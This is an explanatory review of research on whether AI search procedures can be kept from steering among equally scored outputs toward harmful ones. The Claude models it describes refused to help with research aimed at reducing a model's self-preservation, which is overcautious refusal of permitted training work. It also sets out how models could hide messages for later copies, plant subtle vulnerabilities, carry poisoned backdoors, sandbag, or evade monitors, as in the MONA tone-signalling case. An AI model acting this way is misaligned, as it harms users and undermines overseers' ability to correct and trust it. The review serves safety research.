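# Can AI search procedures be made resistant to steering toward harmful outputs?

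## Searching for an answer when many answers are acceptable

In artificial intelligence, a search procedure is any process that produces or compares candidate outputs and returns one that scores well. A chess program searches over moves, and a route planner searches over roads. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, have extended search to free-form outputs such as whole programs, plans and research advice. Many different outputs of this kind can earn the same top score, so something other than the score determines which one the user gets. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warned that a model with aims of its own could exploit the freedom to choose among these outputs. They called this the exploitable search problem.

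### How a search over text or code works

The simplest such search is best-of-N sampling. A model writes N answers to the same request, a checking program called a verifier scores each one, and the procedure returns the highest-scoring answer. The verifier might run a program's unit tests (short automatic checks of its behaviour) or compare the last line of a mathematical solution with the known answer. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) discusses this method alongside tree search, which builds answers step by step and extends the promising partial ones.

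Longer searches feed the results back to the model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, starts from a few simple programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, an evaluator scores the rewrites, and the higher-scoring ones become the basis for the next round. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve beat the previous record on about one in five of more than fifty open problems in mathematics. In AlphaEvolve, a rule that humans wrote in advance decides which earlier programs the model reads. Farahbakhsh and colleagues let the model make that decision too. Their agent queries a database of past attempts, runs its own experiments and chooses which directions to drop. Only the scoring, which runs on a separate server, is out of its reach. The agent's programs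 would have placed first against the human entrants in seven past programming contests, so developers have good reason to give models more control over the search. As they do, keeping the search to its purpose depends more on the score.

Developers use the same kind of score in training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a model attempts many problems, a verifier scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. After enough training, a single answer already reflects a long search. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats training and selection as related, and describes picking among candidates with a verifier as using a reward model at answer time. In both cases, the score is the visible reward, the quantity that developers can compute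 and train on.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* names only one remaining failure for this kind of training, which is that answers can pass the check without being correct. Another is that a correct answer can pass the check and still serve a purpose nobody asked for.

### Tasks with one answer and tasks with many

The number 8,051 has only one prime factorization, 83 × 97, so a model asked to find it can do little except succeed or fail, whatever its aims. A request for a login service, or for the next experiment in a research project, is an under-specified task, meaning that many different outputs earn about the same top score. The model is free to choose any feature of the output that the score does not determine.

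Some choices are left open because the request doesn't address them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". Its example is a travel adviser whose developer specified the tone and ruled out bookings but never mentioned visa rules or weather warnings. Models often fill such gaps sensibly. Across three tasks, they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. But these defaults are fragile. When a new version of a model replaced an old one, large drops in compliance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

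Even when the request is explicit, a choice can stay open because no test covers it. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that were asked for a software library and given access to the tests. The agents put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library itself unused or missing, and the score did not reflect this. A search procedure therefore depends on how tightly the score constrains the answer, and the wording of the request matters only so far as it shapes the score or the model's habits.

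Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four coding agents to extend a small web application and wrote hidden tests that accept either of two implementations. For instance, an identifier could be sent as a number or a string, and a missing record could return an error code or raise an exception. With no relevant code to imitate, all four agents favoured the same option in each of the six pairs. When every existing component of the application used the opposite option, the agents switched to it in 359 of 360 trials. So even when two options score equally, other influences, such as habits from training or nearby code, may almost fully determine which one an agent picks, and whoever controls those influences controls the choice.

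Research tasks constrain the answer even less. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. It adds that work which looks crisp contains many judgement calls. For example, an AI that searches for bad behaviour in another AI must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present the results.

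The number of possible answers grows quickly as small choices combine. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 evolutionary searches on 16 tasks and counted 10,672 different programs, though many scored poorly. According to the research agenda *UK AISI's Alignment Team* (2025), the number of valid solutions to an open-ended task should grow exponentially with the length of the input.

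### A login service with twenty free choices

Suppose a company asks a model to write a login service. The company's tests check that the right password admits a user, that a wrong one does not, and that logging out works. If the model must also make 20 independent two-way choices that don't affect the test results, then 2^20, or 1,048,576, different programs earn the same top score.

Seventeen of the choices are harmless, such as the naming of a data field. The other three affect security:

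- whether the service issues a fresh session identifier after a user logs in, which stops an attacker from planting one beforehand;
- whether password-reset links expire;
- whether the time the service takes to compare secret codes leaks hints about them.

Each of these has a sound option and a weak one. A program is free of weaknesses only if it takes the sound option in all three, which happens in 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the passing programs. So 131,072 programs have no weaknesses and 917,504 have at least one. These numbers are made up for illustration, and real programs do not divide so neatly. They do not estimate how often real models write insecure code.

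Best-of-N sampling does not help the company here. If the model makes each choice at random with equal odds, the selected program will be clean only one time in eight, no matter how many passing programs the model writes, because all the candidates tie. A careful model would always take the sound option on all three choices, while a model with a hidden objective, meaning a second goal unknown to the developers, could always take the weak one. All of these models would earn the same visible reward. Steering means using free choices in this way to serve a hidden objective while the visible reward stays high.

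### Who might steer

The model itself may steer the search toward harmful outputs if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Training can produce such goals by accident. Pfau and Irving imagine asking a deceptive model which experiments to run first. Each piece of advice is sound, but the model systematically leaves out what the researchers have overlooked. When writing code, such a model might create vulnerabilities for later attacks or hide messages for later copies of itself.

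Evidence that deployed models do this is lacking so far. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2025 as simulated research assistants in an AI company and found no sabotage of safety research. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when confident it won't be caught, and in more than a quarter of the scenarios one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned that it might be in a test. The method could also miss steering, because the graders compared each model's work with descriptions of optimal and sub-optimal performance, and a model that steers can perform optimally by that standard.

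The other possibility is that someone tampers with the training. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a trigger appears in its input, from secret loyalties, which lead a model to work for an attacker across many situations without any trigger. They think basic backdoors are already feasible and sophisticated secret loyalties may become feasible in the near future. In their hypothetical scenario, a foreign intelligence service floods public code repositories with poisoned examples, and a widely used coding agent learns from them to add subtle bugs to American software. The bugs are rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code. For the login service, such an agent would pick weak options that also appear in programs written honestly, so no single program would reveal the tampering.

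An attacker may not need much poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed with dataset size. Banerjee and Aarne put the number at 250. Those models are small compared with today's leading systems, and a simple trigger is much easier to plant than a lasting loyalty. The result is therefore more relevant to an attacker's access to training than to how subtly the attacker can change a model's behavior.

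### Low stakes, high stakes and correct answers

How much steering matters depends on how much harm one bad output can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the average over a long period counts. A flawed login page for a hobby forum would be low-stakes. In a high-stakes setting, a single bad output can cause a catastrophe, as a flawed login service might if it controls access to a power grid.

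Low stakes make safety easier because developers can keep collecting data and retraining, which changes the model's behaviour before the damage from its mistakes becomes irreversible. Christiano's formal goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with an aligned one, should grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the total value, k is the delay before retraining takes in new data, and T is the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions therefore allow only twice the total shortfall, which halves the allowed average loss per decision.

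The argument for reaching this goal assumes a perfect objective, one that assigns every decision its true value. A score that rates the sound and weak versions of a login service equally does not meet that assumption. Retraining on a million more login services would not push the model towards the sound ones, and the loss would grow in proportion to T. Christiano recognized that low stakes per decision do not make the decisions safe as a whole, because a situation can deteriorate through a thousand tiny changes, none of which humans understand.

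Better oversight does not solve the problem if it rewards only correctness. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe. Two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, a human or simulated human judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. The paper defines honesty as outputting correct answers and aims to show that the agent errs in at most a small fraction ε of cases. Even that guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because standard learning theory treats the errors as random. The agenda of *UK AISI's Alignment Team* notes that, in the worst case, the model chooses where they occur.

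Even if ε were zero, the model could still choose among acceptable answers. Two login services can both be correct answers to a request, just as two research suggestions can both be good, and a judge who checks only correctness must reward them equally. Buhl and colleagues concede that debate over a research paper's truth might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and they name unexploitable search as the intended remedy. For example, if a thousand companies receive login services with randomly chosen weaknesses, an attacker must probe each one, but if all the services share the weakness the model prefers, an attacker who finds it in one can exploit it in the rest.

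Pfau and Irving accept that the same concern arises in high-stakes settings. But they expect that any method that could guarantee there are no vulnerabilities in those settings would also block steering, so they focus on the low-stakes case.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory describe how a model uses its free choices. The first, entropy, measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits. The entropy of a distribution P over outputs y is H(P) = Σ P(y) log₂(1/P(y)). A fair two-way choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If a model takes one option nine times in ten, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and if it always takes the same option, the entropy is zero. The entropies of independent choices add up, so a model that flips a fair coin for each of the 20 choices in the login service has an entropy of 20 bits.

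Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another. For a model P and a reference Q, it is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/Q(y)). Suppose the reference flips a coin for all 20 choices, while the model flips coins for the 17 harmless ones and always takes the weak option on the other three. Each program the model writes then has probability 1/2^17 under the model and 1/2^20 under the reference. The ratio is 8, so the divergence is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats with natural logarithms. The result depends on the order of the distributions, and D(Q‖P) is infinite here because the reference sometimes writes programs that the model never does.

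Ordinary training already uses KL divergence. The objective in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rewards a high average score and subtracts a multiple of the model's KL divergence from a reference model, which discourages the model from drifting far. The penalty depends only on the size of the drift, not its direction. A model that always takes the three sound options also has a divergence of 3 bits from the coin-flipping reference.

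## The exploitable search problem stated precisely

A careful model and a steering one can have the same KL divergence, so defining steering requires a second score that rates how well outputs serve the model's own purpose. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving add such a score and ask how to stop a model from scoring well on it while keeping its visible reward.

### Two scores for one output

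Let X be the set of possible requests and Y the set of possible outputs. The visible reward R assigns each request x and output y a number R(x, y) between 0 and 1. An agent A responds to request x with output A(x). Its average reward over requests drawn from a distribution μ is E[R(x, A(x))].

The best possible output is usually too expensive to find. Pfau and Irving therefore compare the agent with A\*, an agent whose average reward is close to the best achievable in practice, and let it fall short by a small slack ε:

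E[R(x, A(x))] ≥ E[R(x, A\*(x))] − ε

An agent that meets this condition might still pursue a high score on S, an objective that rates outputs, like R, but is hidden from the developers. Or it might try to use its choice of output to pass extra bits of information to whoever reads the output later. The exploitable search problem is to find a training procedure that blocks one of these aims while the agent stays within ε of A\*. Pfau and Irving look for such a procedure in a game between two models.

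For the login service, R is 1 for all 1,048,576 passing programs, so a model can steer among them without any slack. Let S be the share of the three security choices on which a program takes the weak option. A careful model scores 0 on S, one that picks options by coin flip averages 1/2, and a steering model scores 1.

Slack makes the problem worse because the condition limits only the average. With ε = 0.01, an agent that could otherwise score 1 everywhere may lose 0.01 on every request, or fail one request in a hundred completely and answer the rest perfectly. Over a thousand requests, it could choose its ten failures to harm ten particular customers. Averaging is reasonable only in a low-stakes setting. One participant in the discussion under Pfau and Irving's post guessed that everything depends on how much "wiggle room" the slack leaves.

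A search is unexploitable if no agent within the slack can push S much above the score that an indifferent choice would give. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research questions, describes the goal as a proof that a system makes no "use" of its free choices and picks arbitrarily among equally good options. Arbitrary picks can still be bad, as the login services show. An unexploitable search would cut the share with all three weaknesses from 100% under the steering model to 12.5%, but seven in eight would still have at least one weakness. That fraction is the base rate of harm, the share of harmful outputs among all those with high visible reward.

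### Counting the hidden bits

In the channel version, the agent holds some extra bits z, which have nothing to do with the request, and wants a reader of y to recover them. Pfau and Irving measure the channel by its Shannon capacity, the largest amount of information that y can carry about z. For a fixed request, that information is

I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z),

the entropy of the output minus the entropy that remains once a reader knows z. The capacity is the maximum of this quantity over all distributions of z.

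Suppose the model sets each of the 20 free choices in the login service according to one bit of z. If the bits are random, H(y) is 20 bits and H(y | z) is zero, so each program carries 20 bits of information about z. A model that makes each choice by flipping a coin also has an H(y) of 20 bits, but knowing z does not help predict its output, so it transmits nothing. The two models' programs look equally random to an observer without z, so variety in the outputs does not rule out a message. A model can also make its message look like coin flips by encrypting it.

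Over a thousand requests, the channel carries 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. That is about 400 words of plain English, enough to hold instructions to a later copy of the model.

Shannon capacity suits a long series like this one, but *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that it is the wrong measure when an adversary sees only one output or a few. An alternative, min-entropy capacity, measures how much an output can improve the adversary's chance of guessing the secret in a single try. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a model writes its 20-bit message into one login service in a thousand, chosen at random, and fills the others with random bits. Its Shannon capacity is only about 0.009 bits per service. But a reader who assumes that any one program contains the message will guess it correctly about once in a thousand tries, compared with once in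 a million by blind guessing. This thousandfold improvement corresponds to a min-entropy capacity of 10 bits. The Shannon figure is a fair guide for a thousand hobby forums but badly misleading for one service that guards a power grid.

### How harm builds up over many requests

Pfau and Irving are mainly worried about objectives that span many requests. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows how quickly small errors can add up. Christiano's bound on the total shortfall, ρk√T, assumed a perfect training objective. If debate training leaves the agent wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, the bound becomes, up to a constant factor,

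ρk√T + ρε′T.

Retraining does not shrink the added term.

Because nobody knows where the reward fails or what those failures would do, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. They ask how many bad actions, Z, it would take to sabotage a research project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Z is 20 and that an agent errs in 1% of the 500 actions it takes in each run. One run contains about five bad actions, which is too few to sabotage the project. But if errors from separate runs can build on one another, four runs would produce about 20 bad actions, which is enough.

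To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues would wipe the agent and its datacentre after each run. They list two ways the wipe could fail. The agent might interfere with it, or copies of the agent might coordinate without exchanging messages, since they run on the same underlying system and each can work out what the others would do. This coordination can be as simple as always choosing the same weak option when writing a login service, which requires no memory of earlier runs. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect even without bad intent, because shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than human work.

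In the discussion under the post, Pfau proposed that a method for this problem could aim for low correlation among vulnerabilities, so that the model would have a hard time choosing ones that all serve the same side objective. Some vulnerabilities would remain, but the model could no longer combine them into a plan.

### From a blocked channel to a blocked objective

Pfau and Irving care mostly about the hidden-objective version, but it is awkward to build a method around because S is unknown. The channel version does not mention S. They suggest that solving it would roughly solve the hidden-objective version too, because an agent that cannot use its output as a high-capacity channel will find it hard to optimise other functions.

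The three security choices in the login service together have eight possible settings. If each setting is the goal of a different hidden objective, an agent that could reach any of the eight on demand could also send a three-bit message by choosing which one to reach. So if the output cannot carry three bits, the agent cannot reach all eight goals on demand.

The argument concerns an agent's ability to pursue any objective it likes, and it does not rule out the pursuit of one particular objective. A model that always takes the three weak options, whatever z is, has a channel with zero capacity but the highest possible score on S. The same is true of a model that weakens only the services it writes for banks. Its capacity is also zero because the request alone determines whether the program is weak, and z is independent of the request. Closing the channel takes the choice away from the agent,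 but this protects the company only if something unrelated to S, such as a coin flip, then determines the choice.

### Confinement and the single bit

Even if a limit on the channel holds, the remaining bits may do a great deal of damage. Computer security has dealt with such leaks since Lampson (1973) asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages is not enough because, for example, the owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill could still leak "a few bits or tens of bits". Unlike bad performance, which shows up in wrong outputs, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

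Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, much as Buhl and colleagues wipe their datacentre. For the service's bill, he proposed that the customer work out the amount and the service accept or reject it, as in a purchase order. A company cannot do this for a login service, because working out the output would mean writing the program itself. It can still use Lampson's less demanding alternative for covert channels and accept some leakage while bounding its rate.

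Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that such a bound loses much of its value when the sender and receiver can reason. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's record first. Two capable agents with enough shared background can each work out which single fact would do the most damage, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. They can settle on the same question without communicating, so the channel has to carry only the answer, and a yes or no takes one bit. Lampson's bill could carry that bit by ending in an odd or even number of cents.

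By Schroeder de Witt's account, a limit on information supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- the sender is not strategic, so it does not single out the most damaging fact;
- the parties lack the common knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact without communicating;
- the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

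A misaligned model fails the condition about strategy by assumption. If the receiver is another copy of the same model, it shares nearly all the sender's knowledge, so the condition about common knowledge probably fails too. That leaves only the comparison between capacity and entropy. It works when the harm is spread over a long record, such as a stolen customer database, because a modest reduction in capacity may be enough. If the harm depends on one yes-or-no fact, capacity has to be cut to almost zero.

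Research on information leakage offers a general link between bits and harm. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) measures a leak as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between what an adversary can expect to gain after seeing the output and what it could expect to gain before. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* reports that this leak never exceeds the min-entropy capacity, whatever the adversary is trying to gain, a result known as the "miracle" theorem. A one-bit channel can therefore at most double the expected gain, even if the agents pick the most damaging aim.

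Doubling a very large loss is already serious, and the theorem also requires that gains never fall below zero. Suppose an attacker knows that one of a hundred login services protects something worth 100 units, and that it would lose 10 units through exposure if it broke into any of the other 99. Attacking one at random has an expected value of 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 units, so the attacker doesn't attack and gains nothing. Now suppose the model that wrote the services marks the valuable one by giving a data field an unusual name. Naming that field was one of the 17 free choices that looked harmless, yet the mark gives the attacker one bit per service and raises its gain from zero to 100 units.

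Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and the channel version still has some use, because a cap on capacity would prevent a model from passing on the 20,000 bits in the earlier example. But the cap cannot replace a limit on S when one well-chosen bit is enough to do the harm.

### Steering and withholding

Steering differs from withholding, in which a model deliberately fails to give its best answer. The literature calls this sandbagging, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls it exploration hacking when a model does it during training to keep training from changing its behaviour. In the notation above, a withholding model earns clearly less visible reward than it could, while a steering model stays close to A\*.

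Pfau and Irving give the example of a research adviser that keeps quiet about what the researchers have overlooked. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected in a comment that this is really withholding. If two answers recommend the same sensible experiments but only one adds that the control group is contaminated, a grader who checks each answer for mistakes may give both full marks. A grader who compares them side by side will prefer the one with the warning, provided the grader can recognise the problem once somebody points it out. So under reasonable training, a model that leaves out the warning gets less reward.

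Greenblatt thought the central case was instead an answer that does well on everything anyone can check while very subtly serving a side objective. It might contain a security flaw, persuade the reader of something unrelated or rig an experiment to give the wrong result. Even some of these cases become cases of withholding if a second model is rewarded for criticising the answer, because a critic that stays silent about a real flaw gives up reward. This works only if human judges can tell real criticisms from invented ones often enough that critics get more reward for being honest.

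Pfau replied that research sabotage can differ from withholding in two ways. First, a harmful answer may be easy for a model to find while an explanation of the harm that humans would recognise is hard to find, so neither a comparison nor a critic lowers the reward. Second, a harmful plan may be spread over k steps. Reviewers who could catch any single catastrophic step might still miss the plan, for instance because no reviewer or critic sees the whole history. Randomising the model's choices could break up such a plan even if nobody identified it.

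Greenblatt accepted that sabotage can take forms other than withholding, and maintained only that the published example was withholding. Greenblatt is right about that example, as long as the training compares answers and the researchers would recognise the omission. Whether an omission counts as steering depends on R, and developers can sometimes turn steering into withholding by grading more carefully. How often they can do this depends on how many harms humans can recognise with help. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-made alignment research may rest on arguments that humans cannot evaluate, and that optimisation concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Both problems would support Pfau's reply about missing explanations, but the warning is a forecast and they do not measure how common such cases are.

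Turning steering into withholding helps only if training can overcome withholding. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can be made to resist reinforcement learning by holding back. Withholding also undermines the definition of the exploitable search problem, because developers must estimate the reward of A\* from observed performance. If every model they test holds back, the estimate is too low, and an agent can fall far short of its real best while appearing to stay within ε.

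The boundary between the two behaviours is sometimes unclear. Jang and colleagues count a model as exploration hacking if it earns close to the highest reward while guiding its training towards behaviour that it prefers and its developers do not want. That model is steering under the definitions used here.

### Short-sighted reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also addresses plans spread over many steps. It defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits an action with the rewards that follow it. The paper's method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits an action only with its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The agent can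 still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer in advance.

In one of their experiments, a language model used a free choice, the tone of its writing, as a channel for information it was supposed to remove. The model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but, when the researchers changed only the nationality, described an English teacher's with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using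 nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions. MONA did not reward the rewriting step for the later decision, so training gave the model no incentive to signal nationality.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the hints came back. Good foresight is also hard to automate. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests versions of MONA in a toy world where an agent can block a camera to collect extra reward. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases. MONA eliminated the cheating with both an ideal overseer and the best learned one, but the agent did what its designers intended 99.9% of the time with the ideal overseer and only 11.9% with the learned one.

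MONA has a more basic limitation for exploitable search, which is that it removes an incentive that training would otherwise create. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a harmful strategy for other reasons. A model that prefers weak login services already earns full reward for each one in a single step, so short-sighted training would leave the preference intact. Pfau and Irving note the overlap between the two problems but look to randomness because it could disrupt a preference that the reward did not create.

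## What experiments show about free choices

In an invented example, seven in eight of the passing login services had a security weakness. Real coding models also produce many programs that work but are insecure, without any sign of a hidden objective.

### Working code with security flaws

Measuring the base rate of harm in code takes two sets of tests. Functional tests check that a program does its job, and security tests attack it. Most developers run only the functional tests, which therefore act as the visible reward. BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks models for complete web backends. Its attacks succeeded against about half of the backends that passed the functional tests, according to Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*

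Their own study covers 32 models from seven families. Each model wrote 100 programs for each of 119 short tasks, from prompts that did not mention security. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but failed the security test ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, its base rate of harm among working programs was 0.28/0.94, or about 30%. Newer models were safer than older ones overall, but every family still produced working programs that failed the security test, and some flaws returned in newer versions.

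When Santos de Moura and colleagues allowed 50 attempts per task instead of one, more tasks had at least one program that both worked and was secure. Best-of-N sampling with functional tests alone would not benefit from this, as with the login service.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks. Its 450 tasks came from 150 real vulnerabilities, with the code around each one removed in three amounts: a function, one or more whole files, or a larger part of the project. Six AI agents had to rebuild the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. The agents' code passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Code from the best agent, Claude Fable 5, passed both the functional and the security tests on only 25.1%.

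The researchers then gave four of the agents the same tasks with one added sentence asking for secure code without plausible vulnerabilities. The table shows the share of working solutions that were vulnerable, calculated from the published pass rates.

| Agent | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 56% |
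| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 73% |

So three of the agents could write more secure code than they did by default, but about half or more of their working solutions were still vulnerable.

A model's base rate of harm varies with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but vulnerable code in 13% of attempts at the short tasks and 64% at the harder ones. Wu and colleagues built every task around a known vulnerability and favoured those with large, complicated fixes, so their figures probably overstate the risk in everyday software. But a program that withstands their attacks may still have flaws they did not test for.

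One of the cases shows how small the decisive choice can be. The agent Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports archives of files in YAML, a text format for data. The description let the agent choose how to read the files. Kimi-K3 used the default reader, which lets an uploaded file specify which program classes to load. Its service passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the reader and passed both sets of tests.

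Security experts who read 20 failed attempts by each agent attributed the flaws to habits. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Kimi-K3 did only what the description spelled out, and when its own tests exposed a security problem, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict. Software libraries matter too. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that programs checking a digital signature were insecure 73% of the time in Go but only 4% in Python, whose library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. These explanations don't require a hidden objective, although reading transcripts cannot rule one out.

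### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Free choices can also carry information that no reader would notice. The clearest evidence is subliminal learning, in which one model acquires a trait by training on output from another model that has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of the work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

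In the basic experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that is not a well-formed list, then train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. A control student trains on lists from a model without that instruction. They then ask both students to name their favourite animal.

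The effect can be very large, but it is uneven. When van der Weijden and colleagues used politicians instead of animals, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. Both students were versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. However, training on numbers from a teacher that favored dogs made Qwen less likely to name dogs, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did.

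The hidden signal was transmitted more strongly as the numbers got shorter, although the researchers had expected single digits to leave less room for it than three-digit numbers. This may be because the signal was concentrated in fewer symbols. Reducing the number of options at each step therefore does not necessarily weaken the channel.

Skills can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated everyday requests. A student trained on those answers became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters than the original model, while a control student did not improve.

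How much this matters for steering depends on which models can receive the signal. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the trained network both start from. To explain this, they argued mathematically that when two models start with the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's output tends to move the student towards the teacher, even in ways unrelated to that output. Two later results fit this explanation. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a student with a different base model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of animal preferences between the Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

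More sensitive experiments have since found that transfer does not require a shared base model, though it is usually weak without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control student. With a shared base model, 97% of students did so, and the median increase among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training data order, the figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent.

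Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. In their tests, the effect vanished when training changed all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it saw the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. Tang and colleagues, however, found transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. The effect is real, but an attacker could not count on it in every training set-up.

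In these experiments, the teacher's preference altered its choice of numbers without any deliberate attempt to send a message. The receiver also has to train on the output, so a company that only runs a login service would not pick up a trait from it. A developer that trains its next model on code written by the current one is more exposed, especially if both start from the same base. This is close to Pfau and Irving's worry about messages to later copies of a model, except that no one composes a message. Messages that a model deliberately hides in ordinary text are a separate concern, and OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of them in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model.

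### The search for deliberate steering

Flawed code or a transmitted preference is not enough to show that a model steers on purpose. In a UK AISI case study, Souly and colleagues looked for sabotage in a setting where a model might have a motive, and found no confirmed cases. In many of the scenarios, an AI research assistant had to help change or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself. Doing the work badly would generally leave that model less changed, or closer to the assistant's own values.

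A second AI system played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. In most scenarios, it had instructions to try to get the assistant to sabotage the task secretly. An AI grader then flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the assistant had given reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one. A skilled saboteur would also try to make its choices look reasonable, and Souly and colleagues say they cannot completely rule out that some of these cases were sabotage attempts.

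The simulation was fairly realistic for ordinary work. When the researchers showed models a simulated coding session and a real one from AISI's own staff, even the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, partly because the stakes were high. When reasoning before answering, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 did not mention the possibility, but this is weak evidence that it failed to recognise the tests, because the researchers could not read its full reasoning.

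Those two Claude models often refused to help, for instance with research meant to reduce a model's self-preservation. The refusals show that a model's trained values can conflict with a research request, though refusing openly isn't steering. A model would need a motive of that sort to steer.

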